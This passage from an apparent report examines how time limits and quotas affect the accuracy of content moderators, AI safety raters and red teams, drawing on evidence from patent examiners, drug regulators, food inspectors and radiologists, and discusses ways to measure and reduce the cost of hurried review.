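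The size of the improvement also depends on how long the humans had. If moderators who spend 19 seconds on each item are wrong 10% of the time, a model with 13% fewer errors is wrong 8.7% of the time, and the moderators would match it if extra time lowered their error rate by 1.3 percentage points. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment with news headlines, people without a time limit made about 10% fewer errors than people with six seconds. In Chang and colleagues' test with pictures of clothing, careful workers made 17% fewer errors than quick ones. Neither task was moderation, but Meta's 13% falls between these two figures. Unless Meta discloses how long its reviewers had for each post, outsiders can't tell whether the models would still do better than people who weren't rushed.

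Meta could reasonably answer that the real alternative to AI is hurried moderators, because no company will pay people to spend five minutes on every flagged post. A model that beats moderators at their usual pace would then be an improvement for users. That argument supports replacing quick human decisions with AI, but the same figure doesn't show that AI can replace careful reviewers in appeals or safety tests, where people are supposed to have time.

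The advantage also seems to vary between types of content. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reports Meta's claim in March 2026 that its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the two tests are comparable, an average of 13% means the models do much less well on some other kinds of content, and may do worse than people on a few. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the possible gains but called the plan "not without risk". In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues list fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrible material among those gains.

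Hurried decisions can also affect the models directly, because Meta trained them on past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers removed posts because de-ranking took longer, as some of Chatterjee's moderators did, a model could learn to remove similar posts, even though this saves it no time. Some of the training decisions came from appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Reviewers may take more care over appeals, but an appeal begins only when someone objects to a decision. If a moderator approves a subtly harmful post and nobody notices, the model gets no correction to learn from.

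The moderators who remain will need lower quotas. In the earlier example, 7% of items took 75 seconds and the rest took 15, so 1,500 items filled an eight-hour shift. If AI handles 90% of the items, all of them easy, then seven of every ten left for people will be hard. The average item will take 57 seconds instead of 19, and a moderator working at the same pace will finish about 505 in a shift. An employer who kept the quota at 1,500 would give moderators about a third of the time they need for the cases the company had judged too difficult for its AI.

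## Natural experiments in other inspection professions

Patent offices, drug regulators and health departments also employ people to look for faults under time pressure, and many record what their staff decided in each case and when. These people are trained, stay in the job for years and make decisions with real consequences. Their records can show how a time allowance affects professionals' work, which studies of AI evaluation have rarely measured.

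Most of this evidence comes from natural experiments, in which researchers study conditions they didn't assign. They look for a rule or event that changed the conditions for some people, or at some moments, for reasons unrelated to the cases being judged. If an examiner gets fewer hours per case from one month to the next while the mix of cases stays the same, any change in the decisions probably comes from the hours. Critics usually argue that something else changed too.

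### Patent examiners who lose time on promotion

An examiner at the US Patent Office searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The office sets the hours allowed for each application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15 percent. An examiner who handles artificial intelligence has 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For simple compound tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

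*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) covers nearly 9,000 examiners and more than 1.1 million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't get easier ones. The researchers compared each examiner's decisions at different grades. Examiners' grant rates were 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. The patent office granted 68% of applications overall.

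Grant rates jumped at each promotion and then tended to fall the longer a patent examiner stayed at the same grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, the rate was more than 5 percentage points below its level just after the promotion. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners slowly learn to build better grounds for rejection, until another promotion leaves them too little time to do so. Higher pay can't explain this pattern, because examiners also get raises within a grade.

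When promotions left patent examiners less time per application, the faults they stopped finding were mostly those that take longest to establish. An examiner can reject an application because one earlier document already describes the invention, or because a skilled person would have found the invention obvious. Obviousness is harder to prove, since the examiner usually has to piece together several documents. Obviousness rejections fell the most after promotions, while rejections on other grounds only levelled off. This is some of the best evidence from any workplace that having less time hurts the detection of subtle faults more than that of simpler ones.

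To check whether the extra patents were mistakes, the researchers looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices approved 44% of the inventions that had received American patents. That share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by examiners at GS-14 than for those granted by examiners at GS-7. This is a rough check, because foreign offices make mistakes too. However, Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that later challenges in the United States also suggest more errors among the extra patents.

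The main objection is that supervisors check senior examiners less. Examiners can sign some decisions alone from partway through GS-13, and all of them at GS-14. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in oversight. Supervisors might still relax informally. Frakes and Wasserman answer that slacking would not particularly affect obviousness rejections, but that answer is weak because a lazy examiner would also drop the most laborious work first. Informal relaxation explains the rise and fall within each grade less well, since supervisors would have to relax at every promotion and then gradually become stricter again.

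### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has accepted review deadlines in return. It promises to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a label, compared with 3% of other drugs.

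The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five warnings, but said that the agency's own records also had gaps. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had such a problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few changes to the list could considerably affect the result. With so few cases, the true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 18 percentage points.

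The agency also rejected the idea that deadlines force it to approve drugs. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said that it "won't approve a drug if we are not ready", according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, published nine years later, FDA researchers Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) examined 219 new drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings. Review timing, which the analysis measured by how close each approval came to the deadline, according to Mezher (2017) in *FDA Officials*, did not predict either outcome. With so few withdrawals and warnings, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it makes the 2008 result less secure.

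Even a solid link between approvals near a deadline and later safety problems would not prove that the deadline caused the problems. Reviewers may take until the deadline on the drugs that worry them, and those drugs would be riskier however long the review lasted. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reduces this problem by looking at when in the year drugs were approved. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.64% of their approvals in December, although the researchers know of no formal target that ends then. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year, so regulators seem to finish more reviews before a break.

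Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that companies had timed risky applications to reach a busy regulator. American drugs submitted when a decision would be expected in December had no more reports than others, so the extra reports were associated with the actual month of approval.

The effect was also larger in busier Decembers. In the United States, when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports. The main weakness is that the number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug and whether anyone reports problems. The researchers still found the effect after allowing for market size in the American data, but their main American estimate falls just short of statistical significance, while the European estimate comfortably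 reaches it.

### Food inspectors at the end of the day

Health inspectors visit several restaurants and kitchens a day and write down each violation they find. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, used the order of these visits as their source of variation. The paper's online supplement lists 5,328 visits that came first in an inspector's day and 3,618 that came second.

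Food safety inspectors recorded 3.2% fewer violations with each further visit, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, an inspector who would record 100 violations at a set of kitchens if they were visited first would record about 88 if they were visited fifth. Inspectors also recorded 5.1% fewer violations when a visit might run past the end of the shift.

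A decline over the day could come from tiredness alone, which a longer limit per visit would not fix. Throughput pressure better explains the result for late visits, because inspectors gain free time by finishing early. The order of visits also isn't random. An inspector might leave the cleaner kitchens until last, and a kitchen can look different at five o'clock than at ten. The effects are small compared with those in the patent data, perhaps because most inspectors still had time to complete their checks.

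Inspectors also recorded more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance. The condition of one kitchen can't affect the condition of the next, so the increase comes from a change in the inspector's standard or attention.

### Radiologists at double speed

Radiologists' work is closest in form to that of safety raters, because they check one case after another for signs of something wrong. The clearest evidence on how speed affects their accuracy comes from a small controlled study, not a natural experiment. In 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The radiologists had 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed, and four of the five did worse when they read faster.

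Each radiologist read only about a dozen cases at each speed, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. In a 2015 interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals with a more ordinary mix of cases. *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, in Radiology Business, reports that two other radiologists, Muroff and Berlin, object to drawing general conclusions from studies with so few readers and images. Their objection matters most if a hospital uses such a study to judge its staff. A naturally fast radiologist may be as accurate as a slow one, even if both would do worse when hurried.

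In another experiment, Edwards and colleagues had fourteen radiologists read ninety images in three batches, each at a different speed. False alarms became less common under time pressure. Nearly all the radiologists coped with half their usual time but said they couldn't keep it up, so a short test may understate the effect of a permanent quota.

Larger datasets mostly concern long sessions and heavy workloads. Elze, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) reanalysed six studies in which 8 to 22 people read between 27 and 100 cases in a session. As sessions went on, readers caught fewer abnormalities in two of five datasets and raised fewer false alarms in two of five, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*. The change was largest for 100 chest CT scans, which had many images per case and a time limit. Readers of 27 mammograms got better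 at catching abnormalities during the session, so people can warm up over a short session.

Tarek Hanna and colleagues (2018) studied 2.9 million examinations at a company that reads scans remotely and found that radiologists made more errors on long shifts and on shifts with more examinations, with the most errors after about ten hours of work. The sample is large, but the study did not assign shifts at random, and busy shifts may also bring harder cases.

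### When there is rarely anything to find

Radiologists who screen healthy people and airport staff who search bags both see long runs of cases with nothing wrong. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how this affects people's ability to find a target. In a rough imitation of baggage screening, people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

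When tools were rare, people often gave up in less time than they normally needed to find one. After many empty pictures, a quick "no" has nearly always been right, so people have little reason to slow down. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues found that people also raise their threshold for reporting a target.

Some of the misses may happen because people press the wrong key. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the higher miss rate for rare targets largely disappeared. But when Wolfe's group repeated this with harder searches, people still missed many rare targets.

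The effect also appears in a real clinic. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. People may concentrate harder in a test than in routine work, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

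A quota could make this worse for AI safety raters, because it rewards them for stopping before the end of a reply, which the rarity of harms already encourages. Suppose each reply has 480 words and takes two minutes to read at 240 words a minute, a harmful passage is equally likely to be in the first, middle or last third, and a rater stops reading after finding one. If half the replies are harmful, the rater spends 2 minutes and 40 seconds reading last thirds for every harm found there. If one reply in a hundred is harmful, the rater spends almost 3 hours and 19 minutes.

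Under a quota, the last third is therefore the obvious place to save time. A rater who skips it misses a third of the harms but, when harm is that rare, still judges 99.7% of replies correctly. An accuracy target would therefore not discourage skipping. The problem also grows as models improve, because harms become rarer.

One paper, by Levari and colleagues, provides evidence in the other direction. When clear cases became rare, participants flagged more of the borderline ones. They were judging short proposals and single dots, which they could take in whole. When clear cases are rare, raters may therefore notice less but judge what they do notice more strictly.

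### Which way hurry pushes

In these professions, people with less time mostly let more through. If hurry only made judgements noisier, false alarms should also have become more common, but the records cover false alarms much less well than misses.

| Profession | Easy or default decision | Misses under pressure | False alarms under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Grant the patent | More doubtful patents | No increase in appeals against rejections |
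| Drug reviewers | Approve the drug | More safety problems in some studies, no link in another | Unknown |
| Food inspectors | Record no violation | Probably more, since they record fewer violations | Unknown |
| Radiologists | Report nothing abnormal | More at double speed | Fewer in one experiment |

Patent law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't explain in writing why it fails has to grant it. A grant needs almost no justification, while even a weak rejection takes time to write and may prompt a reply from the applicant. Frakes and Wasserman therefore predicted that time pressure would lead examiners to grant extra patents rather than make errors in both directions.

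Nothing comparable obliges a regulator to approve a drug. Cohen and colleagues think the pressure is informal. The public can count approvals at once, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. A rejection brings immediate protests from the company and perhaps from patients, and nobody sees the injuries it prevented. US regulators also approve around 60% of applications, which may make approval feel like the normal result. But the researchers had no dates for rejections. Regulators may issue more rejections in December too, so the surge in approvals doesn't by itself prove that they favour approval. The extra adverse effects are better evidence of lax review.

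The food inspection data have a similar gap. Fewer violations late in the day could mean that tired inspectors overlook real faults, or that they stop writing down trivial ones. Unless someone inspects the same kitchen again, we can't tell from the count which visit was more accurate.

### What a hurried safety rater does by default

AI safety work has no single default. Where flagging a reply takes longer than passing it, passing is easier, and a strict time limit can make it the only option. If a task closes after 144 seconds and a flag takes 45 seconds, a rater who notices a harm after 110 seconds can't report it in time. Raters are most likely to notice a harm that late when it appears near the end of a reply or needs a fact check.

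On other projects, the harsher decision is quicker, as removal was for some of Chatterjee and colleagues' moderators, or safer for the person making it, because the employer punishes only misses. The same people, given the same number of seconds, could therefore make a model look safer on one project and more dangerous on another.

Raters may also be able to escalate or skip items, as many workers surveyed by the Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity did when time was short. Escalation is the safest default, as long as the next person has more time. If raters keep skipping the hardest items, those items may get no label and disappear from the results.

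A suggested answer could create another default. If software fills in "safe" or a severity of 2 before the rater starts, keeping that answer takes less work than changing it. The rater's errors would then follow the software's, whether it rates too leniently or too harshly. This is a prediction from the other professions, and none of the studies above tested it on safety raters.

### How far the comparison goes

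A GS-14 patent examiner still has between 10 and 23 hours for an application in the two fields above, while some moderators have 19 seconds for a post. If that time were halved, the examiner could drop part of a search and still read the application, but the moderator might not finish reading the post. Accuracy could therefore fall more in moderation than in patent examination when the harm is subtle, but it could barely change for a slur that anyone recognises in two seconds. The rise of 10 to 19 points in patent grants can't serve as an estimate for either kind of post.

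Patent examiners and radiologists have also spent years learning to recognize faults, while many raters have had a few hours of instruction. Experts may know which checks they can safely skip. They may equally be so used to normal cases that they stop looking early, as the mammogram readers perhaps did. It is hard to predict which group's work would suffer more from the same cut in time.

Penalties for mistakes also differ, and they affect which decision inspectors make by default. The Patent Office reviews some of its examiners' work for both missed grounds of rejection and rejections they should not have made. A patient can sue a radiologist over a missed cancer. A crowd worker who approves a harmful reply may lose access to the next batch of tasks or may hear nothing.

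Some mistakes in these professions also come to light years later, when a court throws out a patent or doctors report that a drug has injured people. Researchers can then check how much time the reviewer had. When an AI rater passes a harmful reply, it may go into a training set with the label "safe". Nobody can then link the mistake to time pressure unless the employer kept a record of the time spent and someone checks the label again.

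## How to measure the cost of a time limit, and what reduces it

An employer can measure how much a time limit lowers the quality of evaluation by varying the limit at random. Half the raters might get 144 seconds per item for a week while the other half get 300, and then the groups could swap. The employer also needs a way to tell which answers are wrong, which for raters can be seeded items or a slower second review. Red teams can compare lists of the faults they found.

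### Seeded items

Seeded items, whose answers are known, can show how a time limit affects raters' ability to catch subtle harms only if the employer scores the subtle items separately. An employer can make subtle items cheaply by altering replies that experts have already checked, for instance by multiplying a dose by ten. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a similar, earlier method that generates test questions from data people have already labelled.

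Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of seeded items should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. A rater who labels 400 items would see 20 seeded ones. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but not to measure how a time limit affects one rater's judgement of subtle harms. An employer needs about 90 answers to subtle items under each limit to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 70% to 50%. If ten of each rater's 20 seeded items are subtle, the employer needs at least nine raters per limit.

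Raters can learn to recognise seeded items, especially if the employer reuses a small set. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers may work together to identify these items and then take more care over them than over the rest. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) caught workers passing such checks without doing the work, which was to compare two video clips and say which looked better. The researchers retested 26 workers whose earlier answers had looked suspicious. Fifteen passed the usual checks but failed when the researchers made the worse clip the larger file, apparently because they had been judging by file size.

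With the usual checks, workers in the study rated lightly compressed video almost 2 points worse than the original, on a scale where 3 points means "much worse". The difference was only 0.1 points when workers couldn't use file size to spot the checks. It should be that small, because people can't see such light compression.

In a safety project, seeded replies might stand out because they are shorter than the others or come from an older model. Evaluators could then judge the seeded replies as accurately as before, even while a time limit causes them to miss real harms in other replies. Frequent checks also add to the pressure. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, cite moderators who told the Washington Post that constant measurement of their accuracy was as stressful as a quota.

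### A slower second review

A second review uses a random sample of raters' ordinary work, so raters can't tell in advance which items will be checked. Other reviewers judge the sampled items again with no time limit and without seeing the first verdict. The sample has to include items that the first rater passed, because reviewing only flagged items can reveal false alarms but not missed problems.

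When misses are rare, the sample has to be large. If one in 100 passed items contains a missed harm, a random sample of 100 passed items has a 37% chance of including no misses. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the employer needs about 300 items, which take 25 hours to review at five minutes each. Sampling more heavily from long replies and risky topics would reduce the work, as long as the employer corrects for the uneven sampling when calculating the overall miss rate.

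Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions for testing AI systems. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts who first reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answers fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, later compared the chemistry and biology answers with published studies and judged 29% of them wrong or misleading. The benchmark's makers then did their own check and put the error rate at 18%, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

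Short reviews may not be the main cause of these errors, since FutureHouse blames the incentives for question writers. But two deliberate checks differed by 11 points, so an employer shouldn't treat one slow reviewer's verdict as the truth. It would be safer to have two people review each sampled item separately and then discuss any disagreements.

### Logs of time per item

Time logs cost almost nothing to collect, but they record only how long an item was open. A rater who took four minutes may have been evaluating a difficult reply or taking a phone call.

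Yin, Suri and Gray show in *Running Out of Time* (2018) that logged task times can be misleading. They asked crowd workers to decide whether product reviews of 150 to 200 words were positive or negative, which usually took less than 30 seconds. They randomly gave workers one minute, one hour or one day to finish each task after accepting it. The average time from last opening a task to submitting it was 23 seconds with the one-minute limit, 47 with the one-hour limit and 66 with the one-day limit, but accuracy hardly differed. Most of the increase in time came from a few workers on a few tasks, who had probably taken breaks, so a median would be more informative than an average.

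Workers also differ widely in speed. In Calabrese and colleagues' experiment, the professional moderators' average times ranged from 6.6 to 45 seconds per post. A 20-second limit would hardly affect the fastest but would often cut off the slowest.

More detailed logs help somewhat. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes software that records how workers behave during a task and uses those records to predict errors and cheating. A safety team could record whether raters scrolled to the end of a reply or looked anything up. Scrolling records would show which raters never reached the last paragraph and so couldn't have judged it, but not whether the others read it.

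### Estimating what red teams haven't found

Two red teams that search separately can estimate how many faults they both missed. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, then check how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists software faults among the other things people have counted with this method.

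Suppose one team finds 40 faults and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults. Its 30 would then be half of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 50 different faults (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain. The organiser needs to know which faults both teams found, so a report that gives only the two totals isn't enough.

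The calculation assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a system has 50 shallow faults and 100 deep ones. In a short session, each team finds 80% of the shallow faults and 10% of the deep ones. In a long session, each finds all the shallow faults and half of the deep ones.

| | Found by each team | Found by both | Different faults found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
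|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | 50 | 33 | 67 | 76 | 9 | 83 |
| Long sessions | 100 | 75 | 125 | 133 | 8 | 25 |

The estimated numbers of remaining faults are almost the same, although the hurried teams missed more than three times as many faults. The hurried teams' lists overlap mainly because both teams found the same easy faults, and the formula gives a lower estimate when the overlap is larger.

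The organiser could apply the formula to deep faults alone. Each hurried team finds 10 of them, with one in common, and 10 × 10 / 1 gives the correct total of 100. But this estimate is unreliable because it depends on a single shared fault. It would fall to 50 if the teams happened to share two, and the formula would give no estimate if they shared none.

Estimates can also be too high. If one team concentrates on hate speech and the other on medical advice, their lists will barely overlap even if few faults remain. The same happens if they count every wording of an attack as a separate fault, because two teams rarely choose the same words.

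With many testers, an organiser can use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which compares the number of faults that only one person found with the number that exactly two people found. If one person found each of 12 faults and two people found each of another 6, the formula gives at least 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 faults still to be found. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Chao's approach to prompts for language models, cautions that the result is a minimum and covers only what the same kind of search could still find. A hurried team's estimate therefore covers, at best, the faults that hurried teams can find. To learn about the others, the organiser has to run at least a few long sessions.

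### Tools that save time or reduce distress

Making each decision quicker can relieve time pressure. In Calabrese and colleagues' experiment, each of 25 Snapchat moderators judged 800 posts without help, 800 with a description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words marked and labelled. Marking the words cut the average decision time of 18.14 seconds by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. Accuracy didn't change significantly, even on hateful posts where the researchers had deliberately marked the wrong words.

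This is encouraging, but the researchers measured accuracy against labels from crowd workers, who may know less about policy than the moderators do. People also made the markings, which were correct on 80% of the posts. The best published software of the time produced far less reliable markings. Some moderators also said they still had to read the whole post for context.

Saving 1.34 seconds per post frees about 33 minutes a day for a moderator who reviews 1,500 posts. If the employer keeps the quota at 1,500, the moderator can spend an extra 27 seconds on each of the 75 hardest posts. Raising the quota to about 1,620 would use up all the saved time.

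Other tools are meant to protect moderators from what they see. Das and colleagues tested blurring by having crowd workers sort images into violent, sexual and safe ones. A heavy blur that workers couldn't remove lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. Workers who could uncover part of the image by moving the mouse over it were as fast and accurate as those who saw the image unblurred. Of those who uncovered images by moving the mouse, 18% said such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images and 51% of those who had to click to uncover each part. Each person judged only nine images, mostly clear cases, so the effect over a full shift is unknown.

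*HateBuffer* tested something similar with text. The full version hid the group under attack and softened offensive phrases, but let people reveal the original words. Accuracy was 79% with or without it. People who used it removed 71% of the hateful comments and people who saw the originals removed 62%, but with 20 people in each group, that difference could be chance. It didn't improve their mood or reduce their fatigue.

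The full version also took more time, about 25 minutes per 100 comments instead of 18. A moderator whose quota assumed the faster pace would fall behind and might stop revealing the original words to catch up. An employer who adopted the tool would need to cut the quota by more than a quarter.

### Control over time, and hourly pay

In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues gave 1,079 crowd workers either one minute or one day per review, and paid 3, 4 or 5 cents for each. Accuracy was 88.9% with one minute and 89.4% with one day, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 4 cents, people with a day completed an average of 75 of the 100 available tasks, compared with 65 for people with a minute. The researchers estimate that workers valued the extra freedom as much as a raise of at least $0.86 an hour.

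The employer therefore got more work done for the same price per task by dropping an unnecessary limit. But one minute was about twice as long as most people needed, so the experiment provides little evidence about limits that cut people off before they finish reading.

The case for hourly pay rests mainly on theory and workers' accounts. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned safety raters to hourly pay or a piece rate. A fair experiment would set the piece rate so that both groups earned about the same per hour, then compare how many subtle seeded harms each group caught. Employers who switch to hourly pay can expect to pay for the extra care. At $15 an hour, each extra minute of reading costs 25 cents.

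### Suggestions from AI

Many employers now have software suggest an answer for a person to check. This could leave more time for hard items, but people may accept wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted errors in some.

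People corrected 82% of the mistyped figures and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. An employer who planted only typing errors would conclude that reviewers catch about four in five errors.

In the study, the time people spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy, and they averaged 55 seconds on both right and wrong answers. But after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, slower people were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. People chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more accurate because they were more conscientious. More time also wouldn't help someone who had misunderstood the rules, and such misunderstandings may explain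 many of the misses behind the 31% figure.

Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion did so less often, even when the suggestion was wrong. Safety raters may react the same way if they have to justify every change to an AI's verdict. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. The experiment can't show whether people would have done better without suggestions, because everyone saw them.

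Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. An employer who introduces AI suggestions to raise the quota could therefore make raters less likely to notice wrong suggestions.

Suggestions don't always save time either. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community discussions. In the main set of excerpts, people took an average of 54 seconds per label question without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. Part of the increase may have come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People given suggestions also had to read a list of themes, whereas Calabrese and colleagues' moderators saw marks on the post itself.

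Participants often adopted the suggested labels, which changed the overall results. When Schroeder and colleagues graded the AI against these participants' labels, it scored higher than against labels people had chosen without help. There were no correct answers, so the assisted labels may have been better or worse. But a company that shows reviewers its safety classifier's verdict and then uses their answers to test the classifier will probably overestimate its accuracy. Reviewers in such a test should answer before they see the verdict.

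### Automated red teaming

AI systems can also do some of the attacking. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sets out three arguments for automation: it is faster and cheaper, it spares people from disturbing material, and it makes it easier to run the same tests on many systems. If software can find the shallow faults overnight, people can spend their hours on long sessions.

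Zhang and colleagues accept these benefits but object to treating human time mainly as something to minimise. They point to content moderation, where they think early automation may have led companies to demand faster work from the remaining staff without giving them more support. They would rather use software to make red teamers more skilled, for instance by generating variations on an expert's attack or by training newcomers on examples that gradually become more severe.

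Their argument is an analogy, not a test of whether skilled people find faults that automated attackers miss. It is most convincing for harms that take local knowledge to recognise, such as an insult that only one community would understand. It is weaker where a program can check whether an attack worked, as in OpenAI's exercise with secret PINs, because software can then search for attacks with almost no supervision.

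Automated attackers can have quotas too. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives its system a fixed number of queries and counts the distinct faults it finds per unit of time. An attacker judged only by that count could do well by collecting easy faults, much like a crowd worker on a piece rate. The paper therefore also scores how severe and how new the faults are, and how many of six threat categories they cover. An organiser could judge human teams the same way.

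### Untested proposals

One proposal is to give more time to items that look difficult. Reviewing 1,000 items at 144 seconds each takes 40 hours. In the same total time, an employer could allow ten minutes for each of the 100 most doubtful items and 93 seconds for each of the rest. However, reviewers would then have less time than before to notice a subtle harm in the other 900.

The benefit of the change depends on how well the employer selects the doubtful items. Suppose raters catch 35% of subtle harms in 93 seconds, 50% in 144 seconds and 85% in ten minutes. The new arrangement catches more subtle harms only if more than 30% of them are among the selected 100 items. A random selection would include just 10% of them, so software or a first reader would have to select much better than chance.

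Raters could also help with the selection by escalating items they can't judge in time. That will work only if an escalated item counts toward the quota and pays as much as a finished one. But if escalating is also quicker than deciding, some raters will escalate anything long. The employer could limit this by checking a sample of escalated items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* credits earlier researchers with the related idea of designing payments so that people answer only when they are confident and skip the rest.

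Companies could also publish the time and pay behind their results. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) cites a review of 591 language datasets that found inconsistent quality control and called for standard reports on how people had done the labelling. A useful safety report would state the time limit, the median time people took, how the company paid them and the share of items they skipped. The limit alone could mislead, since a rater paid a low rate per item may use only one of the ten minutes allowed. For red teams, the report should also give the number and length of sessions. These figures would help readers judge how far to trust the results, though publishing them wouldn't make anyone more careful.

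### Reasons to keep a limit

Time limits let an employer cover more material. In 1,000 hours, raters can judge 30,000 replies at two minutes each or 10,000 at six. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful and a fifth of those harms are subtle. Suppose also that raters catch 75% of obvious harms and 20% of subtle ones at two minutes, and 95% and 75% at six.

| | Replies judged | Obvious harms caught | Subtle harms caught | Share of all replies correctly flagged |
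|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes each | 30,000 | 180 | 12 | 0.64% |
| Six minutes each | 10,000 | 76 | 15 | 0.91% |

The faster raters catch twice as many harms in total, so a company that wants many examples of obvious harm to train a filter should keep the short limit. But they catch slightly fewer subtle harms and make the system look safer than it is. Ignoring false alarms, a company using their results would estimate the system's rate of harm at 0.64% instead of the true 1%.

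Speed matters in moderation because people can see a harmful post until someone removes it. Das and colleagues note that some countries can impose very large fines on platforms that take too long to remove certain material. A platform could still hide a doubtful post temporarily while a moderator takes more time to review it, though this would sometimes hide harmless posts too.

A time limit on each item protects moderators from disturbing material only if they also see fewer items or work fewer hours. Someone who spends 19 seconds on each of 1,500 posts spends almost eight hours looking at them. Shorter shifts and limits on the length of red-team sessions reduce exposure more directly.

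Limits also stop people from accepting a task and then forgetting about it, and Yin and colleagues note that employers may use tight ones in surveys to keep people's attention. A generous limit can prevent forgotten tasks without hurrying anyone. To set one, an employer could let raters work without a limit on a batch that includes subtle harms and see how long the slower careful raters take. Basing the limit on the average time would cut many of them off.
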